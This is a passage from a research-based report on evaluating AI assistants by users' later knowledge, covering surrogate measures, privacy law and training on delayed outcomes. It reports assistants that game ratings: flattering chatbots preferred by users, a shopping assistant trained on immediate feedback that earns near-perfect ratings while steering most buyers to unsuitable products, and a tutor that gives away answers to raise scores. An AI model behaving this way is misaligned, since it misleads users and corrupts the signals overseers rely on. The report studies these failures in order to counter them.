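- Quality graders score each of those moments on whether the learner achieved their aim and whether the exchange followed good teaching practice.
- Longitudinal graders track how the same learner's conversations change over time, including how long they persist with a difficult problem and how they plan their study.
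- Standardized tests from outside organizations measure abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory. Students take them through ChatGPT before, during and after they have access.

Schools can also add exam results, attendance and classroom observations.

The classifiers and graders measure conversations, which are only indirect evidence of what someone knows. A student who understands the first answer and closes the window may look less engaged than one who stays confused for an hour. Students without access leave no conversations to grade, so the classifiers and graders can't compare them with users. Standardized tests and exam results can be used to compare the two groups if students take the tests without help, which requires extra care when a test is given inside ChatGPT. The suite also aims to track how accurately learners recall earlier conversations. This comes closest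 to a delayed test of belief accuracy, although a learner can accurately recall an answer that was wrong.

The trial of study mode that led to the suite gave students only one session per exam, nominally 40 minutes long. Technical problems cut into some students' study time in neuroscience, which may be why OpenAI found no clear difference there. OpenAI's announcement gives no margin of error or standard deviation for the 15% gain in microeconomics, so it can't be compared with the effect sizes in other trials.

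The Estonian study, which could show whether gains last, covers nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 as part of a national program that brings AI into schools. *A consequential moment for AI and education*, a later OpenAI newsletter, reports that the Tartu researchers described the study at a meeting in San Francisco, but it gives no results. It calls the evidence on AI and learning so far "early and mixed".

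OpenAI has an interest in the outcome. It sells the product, helped design the measures, and wants to use the results to improve its models. It could choose which of many measures to emphasize without reporting anything false. The universities' involvement helps, especially if they hold the raw data, name the main outcome in advance, and can publish without the company's approval. Like OpenAI, Maryland was evaluating its own product, and it published an unwelcome result.

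### Asking again when something happens

A fixed follow-up date may come before the user has done anything with the answer. Gebreegziabher and colleagues, whose two-week study included the person with the out-of-date workplace policy, built a browser extension, BITE, to deal with this. When someone talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a language model sorts the conversation into one of nine subjects, such as travel, shopping or homework, and the user rates the answer. BITE then checks the emails the user opens in Gmail. If an email is on the same subject and its wording is similar enough to the conversation's, BITE shows the user the old exchange and asks for new ratings. A hotel confirmation, for example, could prompt someone to reconsider earlier travel advice.

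The eight participants had 182 recorded conversations, 69% of them about homework, and rated 71 a second time, on average 44 hours later. Trust fell in 32 of the 40 cases where it changed, and ratings of accuracy fell in 20 of 23. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and with five comparisons it could still be due to chance. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the changes reflect better judgement or hindsight.

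The painkiller company could borrow the method and test people's beliefs when they next buy or take a painkiller. But the version a person used might affect when that happens. If B persuades people to take fewer tablets, its users will take the test later than A's, and some will never take it. A test on a fixed date avoids this problem, so it should provide the main result, and tests after particular events should supplement it.

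### What the linked records reveal

Following users for months means linking what they asked to what they later believed. Either record can be sensitive alone, and together they reveal more. A transcript might show that someone asked about painkillers while trying to get pregnant, and a test three weeks later might show that they still wrongly think ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy. For political questions, the combined record shows what someone doubted, which arguments persuaded them and what they ended up believing. An insurer, an employer or a political campaign could misuse these records.

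The company can reduce the risk by asking for consent in stages. BITE does this with browsing history. It records the sites people visit, the times and the page titles, but keeps them in the browser. When it prompts the user for a second rating, it also requests permission to share the relevant history from between the conversation and the email. People can judge this request better than a general one on the first day, because they know what they did in that period. Three of the eight participants still wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages.

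Asking for consent in stages can bias a trial in the same way as drop-out, for example if B's users trust it more and so agree to share more often. The company should therefore ask for consent to the random assignment and the delayed test before anyone gets A or B. Later requests can cover extras, such as permission to read the transcript, and people who refuse these should stay in the main comparison.

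Local storage keeps data on the user's device. For the painkiller test, a phone could select statements from the pharmacists' bank and send back only the answers and the version. The company already has the conversation on its servers, but it would not need to create a new file linking that conversation to the test.

Claims that processing is "local" need checking. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe BITE's sorting of conversations as on-device, but also say that a 70-billion-parameter model does the work in the backend. Few personal computers can run a model that large, so some text may have left participants' machines.

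When the company needs to combine records, it can give each participant one random code in the file of conversations and a different one in the file of test answers. An outside body, such as a university, holds the table that matches the codes. Someone who steals one file then can't use the codes to connect it to the other, although a detailed transcript may still identify its writer.

Random codes are safer than codes calculated from email addresses, because anyone with a list of addresses can run the same calculation and look for matches. Adding a piece of text, called a salt, to each address before the calculation prevents this as long as the salt stays secret.

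Deletion protects people from future leaks, and the company should set a date for it before the study starts. Akbulut and colleagues also let participants ask for the permanent removal of their survey answers and messages after learning what the study was about. Destroying the table of codes early makes leaks less harmful, but the company may then be unable to find and delete one person's answers. It could set a deadline for deletion requests and destroy the table once it passes. It should also report how many people in each group asked for deletion, because their missing answers can bias the comparison.

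### Differential privacy, with an example

Even an average can reveal something about one person. If the company publishes the average score of 20 users, and then of the same group without one of them, anyone can work out that person's score. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a controlled amount of random noise to published results. For any possible result, it guarantees that

*chance of the result with your answers ≤ e^ε × chance of the result with any other answers in their place*

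The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller is stronger. With ε = 1, the chances can differ by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Suppose an insurer thinks a particular user has a 10% chance of having scored zero. After seeing the published result, the insurer could raise that estimate to at most 23%, even if it already knew everyone else's score.

The amount of noise depends on how much one person can change the result. Say that 800 people used each version and scores run from 0 to 10. Changing one person's score moves their group's average, and so the difference between A and B, by at most 10/800 = 0.0125 statements. The standard method, called the Laplace mechanism, then adds noise with an SD of

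*√2 × 0.0125 / ε ≈ 0.018 statements, with ε = 1*

A true difference of 0.40 statements might be reported as 0.39 or 0.42. This added noise hardly matters, because the study's ordinary standard error is about 0.1 statements.

The noise matters much more for small groups. If only 20 users of each version take blood thinners, one person can move the difference by 0.5 statements. The noise then has an SD of 0.71, which is larger than B's advantage. The privacy protection also weakens with every result the company publishes. Fifty results with ε = 1 each add up to ε = 50, which guarantees almost no privacy. Keeping the total at 1 would mean ε = 0.02 for each result, and the noise would have an SD of about 0.88 statements even with 800 people per group. The company therefore has to decide in advance which few results to publish.

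This kind of differential privacy protects people from readers of the results. The company still holds the original answers, so it also needs the other safeguards.

### Deidentified does not mean anonymous

The archive of corrected data from the conspiracy study, which Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, leaves out names, dates, internet addresses, locations and everything participants wrote in their own words. New codes replace the original identifiers, and the researchers withheld the salt and the tables that would link the two. They published ratings of the AI's persuasive strategies only as totals. They still describe the data as "deidentified, not anonymous", because unusual combinations of answers might identify someone.

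A rough calculation shows why. Five questions with ten possible answers each allow 100,000 combinations. If answers were evenly spread and unrelated, about 98% of the study's 2,094 people would have a combination that nobody else shared. Real answers cluster, but the main file has 54 columns, far more than five. To put a name to a unique row, someone would also need to know some of that person's answers from another source, such as a conversation with a friend or a second survey. An AI company has far more of this outside information than most, because it stores its users' other conversations.

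Participants learned before taking part that researchers might put their data online with identifying information removed. Publication is hard to undo. The original 2024 files remain public in the archive's version history, and even if the researchers withdrew them, they couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

### What EU law requires

European law also distinguishes deidentified data from anonymous data. As of late 2026, the main law is still the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, but data with codes in place of names remain personal data for a company that can reverse the codes. In 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the same coded data may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone.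 If a company sends coded answers to an outside analyst, the analyst may therefore have fewer obligations, but the company's stay the same.

The GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, political opinions and some other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent to a stated purpose, and scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards. In the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and might be for someone else. Questions to an assistant about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets very probably are too. A test about migration or a ballot measure could reveal political opinions, especially alongside the earlier conversation.

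The GDPR also restricts reusing old conversations for a new purpose. A company that collected them to answer users' questions needs consent, a specific law that permits the new use, or a good argument that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data are and how the reuse could affect people. Scientific research counts as compatible if the safeguards are in place, but a study of health data still needs one of the exceptions above.

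Comparing A with B may or may not count as scientific research. In their guidance on consent, EU regulators describe research as a project that follows the methodological and ethical standards of its field. A preregistered study with an ethics review and published results would be much more likely to qualify than a routine product test. Training the assistant on the scores would be a separate purpose, which the company would have to justify separately.

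People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. They can also generally have their data erased, unless erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

When an online service relies on consent, young people can give it themselves from the age of 16, and each country may lower this to as little as 13. Estonia chose 13, so the students in the Tartu study are old enough under that rule. But the rule covers online services, while national law and ethics committees decide when minors can join a study without a parent's permission. Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful when a student feels unable to refuse a teacher. A school may need a legal basis other than consent, and students who decline should be able to do the same work another way without losing marks.

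These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to clarify that scientific research can have commercial aims, and to state that data can be personal for one organization but not for another. A proposal has no legal force, so a company planning a study that runs into 2027 should check what lawmakers have adopted before relying on either change.

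## Predicting the later result from early signals

A delayed test of A against B costs the company about $16,000 and holds up the decision for at least three weeks. If the company could predict the later result from something it measured on the day of the conversation, it could test many more versions for the same money. Cancer researchers have a similar problem. Finding out whether a drug helps people live longer can take years, so they often measure whether tumours shrink instead. Statisticians call an early measurement used this way a surrogate.

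### What a surrogate has to capture

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for a valid surrogate. Let *S* be the early signal, *Y* the late score, *W* the version a person used, and *X* whatever the company knew about them beforehand. The condition is that

*Y is independent of W, given S and X*

Suppose the signal is a quiz straight after the conversation. Take all the users who had the same pre-test score and then got 8 out of 10 on the quiz. If the condition holds, those who used A and those who used B will do equally well, on average, three weeks later.

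The condition fails if a version affects later knowledge in a way the quiz misses. For example, B might persuade people to keep the leaflet and read it the following week. It also fails if something unmeasured, such as an interest in health, raises both the quiz score and the later score. Say B adds one point to everyone's quiz score. The B users who got 8 would then have got 7 with A. They are probably less interested in health than the A users who got 8, and so will probably know less in three weeks. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that ignoring such hidden factors leads to overestimating the late effect. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early signal but makes the late outcome worse.

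An early signal can correlate strongly with the later score and still not show which version of the assistant is better. A pre-test, for example, might have a correlation of 0.7 with the three-week score, but people take it before they use either version.

### The surrogate index

One signal will rarely capture everything that matters. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several into one prediction using two sets of data. In the painkiller example, the old data would cover past users who gave the early signals and also took the delayed test. The new data would cover the experiment with A and B, where the company has only the early signals. The index is the average late score that people with given signals had in the old data:

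*index(s, x) = average of Y in the old data, among people with S = s and X = x*

*predicted effect of B = average index of B's users − average index of A's users*

The prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold. The company must have assigned A and B at random, or adjusted for whatever determined who got which. Prentice's condition must hold in the new experiment. The same signals must also predict the same late score in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

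If the late score rises in a straight line with each signal, the calculation is simple. Suppose the company fits this line to its old data, with confidence on a scale from 1 to 10:

*late score = 2.0 + 0.5 × quiz score + 0.1 × confidence*

| | Version A | Version B | Difference | Contribution to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz straight after | 7.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| Confidence | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
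| Predicted score after three weeks | 6.4 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

With these invented numbers, the company could have chosen B on the first day. But because of the testing effect, the index predicts late scores only for people who were quizzed on the day, and the gap between A and B may be smaller for ordinary users.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian program from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In a randomized trial in Riverside, the program raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the late results and tried to predict them from early employment, earnings and welfare payments, using three other places as the old data. The index predicted 6.1 points with 18 months of signals, but only 1.1 points with three months. The program's effect on employment during the first 18 months was 11.7 points,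 so assuming that the early effect would last would have given almost twice the true figure.

This was a fairly easy test because the first 18 months make up a sixth of the nine-year average being predicted, whereas a quiz on the day of the conversation is not part of the score three weeks later. The result also depends heavily on Prentice's condition. Without assuming it, Athey and colleagues could say only that the effect on employment was between −18.6 and 12.4 points.

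*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found a similar result in a business setting. The researchers waited 18 months to check an index that predicted revenue. Once the index had more than a month of data, its estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. But choosing whom to target using early revenue alone did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

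### A version that raises confidence only

The company might want to use confidence alone, because a confidence rating takes one click and quizzes take longer. Suppose that in the old data, each extra point of confidence went with 0.4 more correct statements three weeks later, because people who had learned more were usually more confident. The developers then give B a more assured tone. Its users' average confidence rises from 7 to 8, but they learn the same things as A's users.

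The index predicts a gain of 0.4 statements, but three weeks later both groups average 6.4. Among people who rated their confidence at 8, A's users average 6.8 and B's users 6.4, so Prentice's condition fails.

If the extra confidence lasts, B has done harm. Suppose both groups favor the right answer on 64% of statements, but A's users give their favored answer a probability of 80% and B's users give theirs 90%. The average Brier score, where lower is better, is then 0.256 for A and 0.298 for B. The company would have released the worse version because it relied on a signal that had worked well in the past.

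Athey and colleagues describe the same problem with advertisements. Clicks predict purchases as long as the advertisements are informative, but clickbait gets clicks from people uninterested in the product. Adding a second signal, such as time spent on the seller's website, reduces the error. Likewise, if the company put B's unchanged quiz score and higher confidence into the two-signal formula, the formula would predict a gain of 0.1 instead of 0.4. The smaller prediction is still wrong, but it is much less likely to determine the company's decision.

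### What online companies have found

Companies that run websites have far more experience than makers of AI assistants with surrogates, which are early signals used to predict later results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that early and late effects are usually in the same direction. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which analyses Netflix experiments, argues that the benefit of running more tests can outweigh the greater reliability of waiting for later results.

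However, the experts named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. Facebook switched off some of its quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more after three months.

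Most changes to an assistant affect the quality of its content, so the 95% from Netflix may be too optimistic. Websites also tend to predict a later measure, such as visits, from an earlier value of the same measure. Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate methods often predict no better. The equivalent for belief accuracy is to predict later accuracy from an unaided quiz on the day of the conversation.

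### Advice, companionship and flattery

Trials lasting several weeks show how far people's first reactions to an AI can differ from the benefit they get from it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. But their well-being was no better than the hobby group's (estimated difference −0.02 on the trial's scale, interval −0.07 to 0.04).

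The trial measured well-being and not belief accuracy. People might have learned something true about their health without feeling any better.

The trial could also have missed a small benefit. People who followed the advice ended up 0.11 higher on the well-being scale than people who didn't. Even if the advice had caused that whole difference, raising the share of people who followed it by 16 percentage points would have lifted the group's average by only 0.16 × 0.11 ≈ 0.02, which was too little for the trial to detect. The trial does rule out the large benefit that someone might expect after hearing that three quarters of users took the advice.

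*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied AI that behaves like a friend. The researchers altered the internal activity of a Llama model so that it acted more or less as if it wanted a relationship with the user, and 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. The friendlier versions also improved people's mood slightly after each conversation, but this benefit faded over the month. At the end, the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

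Some effects appeared only with repeated use. After a month of using a friendlier version of the assistant, people believed more strongly that AI is conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. In a parallel trial with a single conversation, there was no clear difference a month later. A company that measured beliefs after one conversation would therefore have missed the change. There is no agreed answer to whether AI is conscious, so the change doesn't show whether people became better informed.

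Flattering AI also did well on early ratings. In the main study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the flattering AI felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did. However, they showed no gain in intellectual humility and were less satisfied with real-world social contact (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). The researchers also let 500 other people try all three kinds of AI, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. A company that relied on ratings would have chosen the flattering version, though this trial, like the other two, did not test factual knowledge.

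### Ratings and quizzes

User ratings are a tempting early signal because they often differ widely between groups. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), learners who got Socratic feedback, which uses questions to lead them to the answer, rated their own learning 0.52 SD higher than learners who got only explanations. By the usual formula, a study needs about 58 people per group to detect a difference that size.

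Studies that compare ratings with lasting knowledge suggest that ratings predict it poorly. The students who reread a passage most often were the most confident that they would remember it, but remembered the least after a week. In the trial across 19 universities, AI tools raised exam scores but not course evaluations. In Corbett and Tangen's trial, people found the unrelated AI chat more engaging than the textbook, though they learned nothing from it about their misconception. Waiting before asking for a rating helps somewhat, since Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that some people changed their ratings after trying the advice.

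An immediate quiz has better evidence behind it. Several trials measured the same gap between groups early and late:

| Comparison | Help during the first test? | Early gap | Late gap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search over ChatGPT, programming | No | 12 points | 13 points | 2 days |
| AI tools over no AI, studying a topic | No | 6.7 | 5.1 | 1 week |
| Chatbot over textbook, psychology myths | No | 9.8 | 12.2 | 10 days |
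| Chatbot over voter guide, ballot measures | Yes | 13.7 | 0.3 | About 1 week |
| AI verdict over unrelated news, repeated claims | Yes | 27.0 | 8.2 | 10 days |

(The early figure for ballot measures covers only the detailed questions. By two months, the gap for psychology myths was 8.1 points and no longer statistically significant.)

Most of the gap between groups lasted until the later test if people took the first test without help, but most of it disappeared if they had the chatbot or assistant available while taking it. Five comparisons are too few to establish a rule, and some of the gaps on the later test have wide margins of error. The experiment with reread passages also shows that even an unaided quiz can favor the method that does worse later.

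### Reading the transcript

The company already has the conversations, so taking a signal from them would require almost no extra work. One obvious signal is the user's effort, such as how many questions they ask. In the advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues combined the number of messages, questions and objections into a measure of engagement. This measure did not clearly predict whether people later followed the advice, but their stated intention to follow it did. In the Althea experiment, users of the guided version tried more ways of checking claims but were no more accurate ten days later.

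*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI tried to manipulate people. Conversation length had almost no correlation with how far their beliefs moved in the AI's direction (0.05), and going along with the AI without resistance had a modest one (0.28). Both correlations are with immediate belief change under manipulation, so a user who seems cooperative and interested may simply be easy to mislead.

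A second language model could instead read each transcript and grade how well the assistant taught. Such grades can agree quite well with people's. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight experienced mathematics tutors scored a set of responses, and their rankings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.71 with a model's.

Agreement with tutors doesn't guarantee that the grades predict learning. Suppose the tutors' own scores had a correlation of 0.5 with what students knew three weeks later. If *a* is the correlation between grader and tutors, and *b* the correlation between tutors and later knowledge, the correlation between grader and later knowledge can lie anywhere in the range

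*ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))*

With *a* = 0.71 and *b* = 0.5, that range is about −0.25 to 0.96, so the grader's scores could predict learning very well or be slightly negatively related to it. For instance, the grader might reward clear explanations, as the tutors did, but miss whatever made the tutors good judges of learning.

Researchers have rarely collected the data needed to tell whether early signals predict later learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examines 88 studies of AI tutoring. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, 10 directly measured what people learned, and one tested transfer or delayed retention. One system the paper discusses increased students' engagement but gave them no significant short-term learning advantage over reading. The graders in OpenAI's measurement suite could eventually provide better evidence if the Estonian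 study compares their scores with later test results.

### Simulated users

The cheapest option would use no people. The company could instruct a language model to play someone who thinks ibuprofen is gentle on the stomach, let it talk to A or B, and then quiz it. The company could run thousands of these conversations overnight and try both versions on the same simulated person.

For this to work, the simulated user has to respond to a change in the assistant as a real user would, not just sound like one. According to Adak and colleagues, teachers find simulated students unrealistically attentive, and comparisons show that these students differ from real learners in the errors they make and how they learn. A model may also reveal knowledge that its character shouldn't have. These problems could make a poor explanation look effective.

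Predicting a delayed result is harder still. A model told that three weeks have passed doesn't forget as a person does, so it has to predict what a person would have forgotten. The comparisons that Adak and colleagues describe don't show that simulated users can predict what real people know weeks later. Simulated users may help find confusing answers before a trial, but the company has no good reason to choose between A and B based on the simulated users' scores.

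### Checking the surrogate

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments. The company can use each delayed test to check Prentice's condition by predicting people's late scores from their early signals and pre-test, then seeing whether knowing which version they used improves the prediction. If it does, the surrogate is incomplete or a hidden factor is distorting it. In the GAIN data, employment was still 5.2 percentage points higher in the program group than in the comparison group after adjusting for three months of signals. After adjusting for 18 months, the difference was 0.4 points.

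How often to check depends on how much the assistant changes. A company that compares two versions every week could reasonably run a delayed test on one randomly chosen comparison each month, and another whenever it introduces a new model. With four new models a year, that makes 16 delayed tests a year, at a cost of about $260,000.

The other 36 comparisons would cost only about $2,000 each, because they need fewer people and nobody has to come back. If each point on the immediate quiz predicts half a point three weeks later, a late gain of 0.1 SD corresponds to an immediate gain of 0.2 SD, which takes 200 people per group to detect instead of 801. The total for the year would be around $332,000, compared with $845,000 for a delayed test every week. This saving depends on the one-half weight being correct. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate's margin of error, even when narrow,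 accounts for chance but not for mistaken assumptions.

One check is also quite imprecise. With 801 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.14 statements, so the company could tell if a predicted gain of 0.2 was really zero, but not if it was really 0.1. Over 16 checks, the company would know the average error of its predictions to within about 0.04 statements, though predictions that are accurate on average could still be far off for one version.

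Once the company has run many experiments with delayed tests, it could calculate the weights from those experiments by comparing early and late differences. This avoids some problems with the old data but introduces another. If version B's group happens to include more knowledgeable people, B will look better on both tests. Early and late differences would then be correlated across experiments even if all the versions were identical. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and take the early difference from one half and the late difference from the other.

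The company should also run the delayed test on some versions that had poor early scores. Otherwise it will have later results only for versions that scored well early, and will miss any that make people work harder at first but remember more later.

A new model is the most important reason to check the weights again, because they describe how people learned from the old one. A weight from one trial can be far off in another, as the table shows. Students who used AI to study a topic kept 76% of their early advantage after a week. Applying that figure to the 27-point gap in the Althea experiment gives a predicted lead of about 20 points ten days later, but the actual lead was 8. A new model might write summaries so clear that almost anyone can pass a quiz a minute later, including people who will soon forget the answers. It might also use records of past conversations to remind users of facts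 they have half forgotten, so the old weights would underestimate what they will know.

Smaller changes can break the link too. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before. Similarly, if the painkiller company started ending each conversation with a summary of the facts on the quiz, its quiz scores would rise, but only another delayed test could show whether users had learned more.

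## Training assistants on later results

Until now, the company has used delayed tests to judge versions of the assistant it had already built. It could instead use the scores as a reward signal, so that training makes a kind of reply more common if the people who received it knew more three weeks later. OpenAI has said it wants to improve its models based on learning outcomes. The experiments published so far mostly use simulated people, because training on real people's later beliefs is slow, noisy and expensive.

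### From a test score to a better reply

In ordinary RLHF, a judgement arrives soon after the reply and applies only to that reply. Delayed scores come in slowly, and from only some users. In the two-week study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, people gave second ratings to fewer than half of their conversations, and a test would probably get fewer responses because it takes more effort than a rating. Their browser extension doesn't update any model or determine which of a person's two ratings is right, but a company that trained on the ratings would have to decide which to trust.

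The company also has to work out which reply produced the result, a problem known as credit assignment. A user might get six replies about painkillers in one conversation and fifty more about other things before the test. The simplest solution is to give all six replies the same reward. Useless replies will appear in both good and bad conversations, so the errors should cancel out over enough users. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train a mathematics tutor, giving each whole conversation one score. The student was a language model, so the researchers could run eight conversations on the same problem and favor those that scored above average. A company can't repeat a conversation this way with a real person, who would remember the earlier ones.

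A cleaner method is for the company to choose at random between two possible replies at one point in the conversation and leave everything else alone. Any difference in later scores, beyond chance, must come from that reply or from what it led to. But one reply usually has a smaller effect than a whole conversation. If six replies contribute equally to an effect of 0.2 SD, each accounts for about 0.03 SD, and detecting an effect one sixth the size takes 36 times as many people.

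By the time the scores arrive, the model has often changed. With a three-week delay, the company could complete at most 17 rounds of training and testing a year. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues generated new conversations with the latest version of their tutor throughout training, so their scores always applied to the current model. The painkiller scores would apply to the assistant as it was three weeks earlier. The company could use them to train a reward model, which would then score the new version's replies immediately, but the reward model's predictions become less reliable as the replies become less like those it was trained on.

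The same difficulty arises with subjects that nobody tested. The pharmacists' questions cover painkillers, but users also ask about tax and tenancy law. A reward model might learn from the painkiller data that people remember a dose better when it comes first. The data don't show whether people also remember a tax deadline better when it comes first, or whether putting it first would make them less likely to remember a more important exception.

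### How little one comparison shows

Suppose the better of two replies raises scores three weeks later by 0.1 SD. The company shows each reply to one user, tests both users, and labels the reply whose user scored higher as the winner. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the chance that the label is right is

*Φ(0.1/√2) ≈ 0.528*

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* SDs above its center. The label is right about 53% of the time, when tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time.

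Now assume that a paid rater who reads both replies picks the better one 73% of the time. This figure is only an assumption, and the real one would depend on the subject and the rater. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) describes noisy comparisons like these as correct labels, a fixed share of which have been flipped. If a label is right with probability *p*, the surplus of right labels over wrong ones is 2*p* − 1 of the total, which is 0.46 for the rater and 0.056 for the delayed test. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the delayed test needs about

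*(0.46 / 0.0564)² ≈ 67*

times as many labels, or roughly 70 times. This rule ignores a small difference in how much the two kinds of label vary. Allowing for it, a majority vote needs about 10 rater labels to pick the better reply 95% of the time, and about 850 delayed ones, which is closer to 85 times as many.

These figures assume that the comparisons are independent and that similar users got the two replies. If the effect is only 0.05 SD, the ratio rises from 67 to about 270. A pre-test that correlates at 0.7 with the later score would halve the original ratio of 67 to about 34, and using the size of the difference between scores, instead of just which reply won, would reduce it by roughly another third.

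The calculation overestimates raters because it assumes that they try to pick the more informative reply and make only random mistakes. If raters consistently prefer the more flattering reply, collecting more ratings only makes the company more confident in the wrong answer. Delayed labels are much noisier, but if the test is sound, the more informative reply will score higher on average.

Liang and colleagues, whose work on misleading sales advice came up earlier, trained their models on 10,000 comparisons. Getting equally reliable information from delayed tests, with a pre-test, would take about 340,000 comparisons, or 680,000 completed tests. At the earlier price of about $10 per completed test, this would cost around $7 million. A large AI company could afford that for one subject, such as painkillers, but it would have to pay again for other subjects and for models that write very differently.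 It would also need a legal basis for using people's results in training. If it randomly flipped enough labels to provide differential privacy with ε = 1, it would need almost five times as many comparisons.

### Simulating hindsight

Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating what happens after the conversation. Their method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). In their main experiment, it works like this:

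1. A language model plays a shopper who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The shopper can choose between three products but can't see their features.
2. The shopper asks the assistant, which can see the features, and then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. Another model, called the world model, simulates the outcome. The shopper might discover that the television doesn't have 8K resolution after all.
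4. A simulated judge compares two of these episodes, knowing how each turned out, and picks the one with the better service.
5. Training makes the assistant more likely to give the kinds of reply that won.

Standard RLHF leaves out step 3, so the judge has to rely on a prediction that the assistant can influence. In RLHS, the prediction comes from a world model that doesn't rely on the assistant's description of the product. The world model can still make errors, but the assistant can't gain by causing those errors.

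The researchers scored each purchase −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the shopper bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. These are the results for one model, Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction rating | Value of the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
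| Simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated hindsight, weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the shoppers who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback ended up with an unsuitable product, even though they gave nearly perfect ratings. In the last row, the assistant's own small model served as the world model, and most of the benefit remained. Simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice showed a similar pattern.

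Liang and colleagues then tested assistants based on a newer model, Llama 3 8B, with 200 people. Right after the conversation, people rated the immediate-feedback assistant 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight assistant 3.69. After buyers found out whether their product met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 for the immediate-feedback assistant and 3.71 for the hindsight assistant. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with immediate feedback and 23% with hindsight.

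Some evidence suggests that the training also carries over to other subjects. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B only on shopping, then tested it on tasks that measure how often a model makes things up. Its average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training, and was 0.43 with immediate feedback.

These are good results for a problem whose outcome follows directly from the product's features. Participants chose among prepared questions, got replies written in advance, and learned the outcome in the same session, so the study didn't measure what they remembered. Liang and colleagues also prove that a judge who sees further ahead will make choices closer to those of an ideal judge, as long as later consequences count for progressively less. But seeing further doesn't help if the simulation is wrong, and for the painkiller test the world model would have to predict forgetting, which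 is also a weak point of simulated users.

### Tutors trained on simulated students

Tutoring has attracted more of this work because a mathematics problem has a clear answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues started with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and had it tutor another model through 10,000 problems. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the problem several times. The reward was

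*share of attempts solved − λ × (1 if a judge rejected the teaching, otherwise 0)*

The judges were language models that checked whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether it had been helpful. The number λ sets how much a failed check counts.

| Tutor | Rise in problems solved | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
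| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

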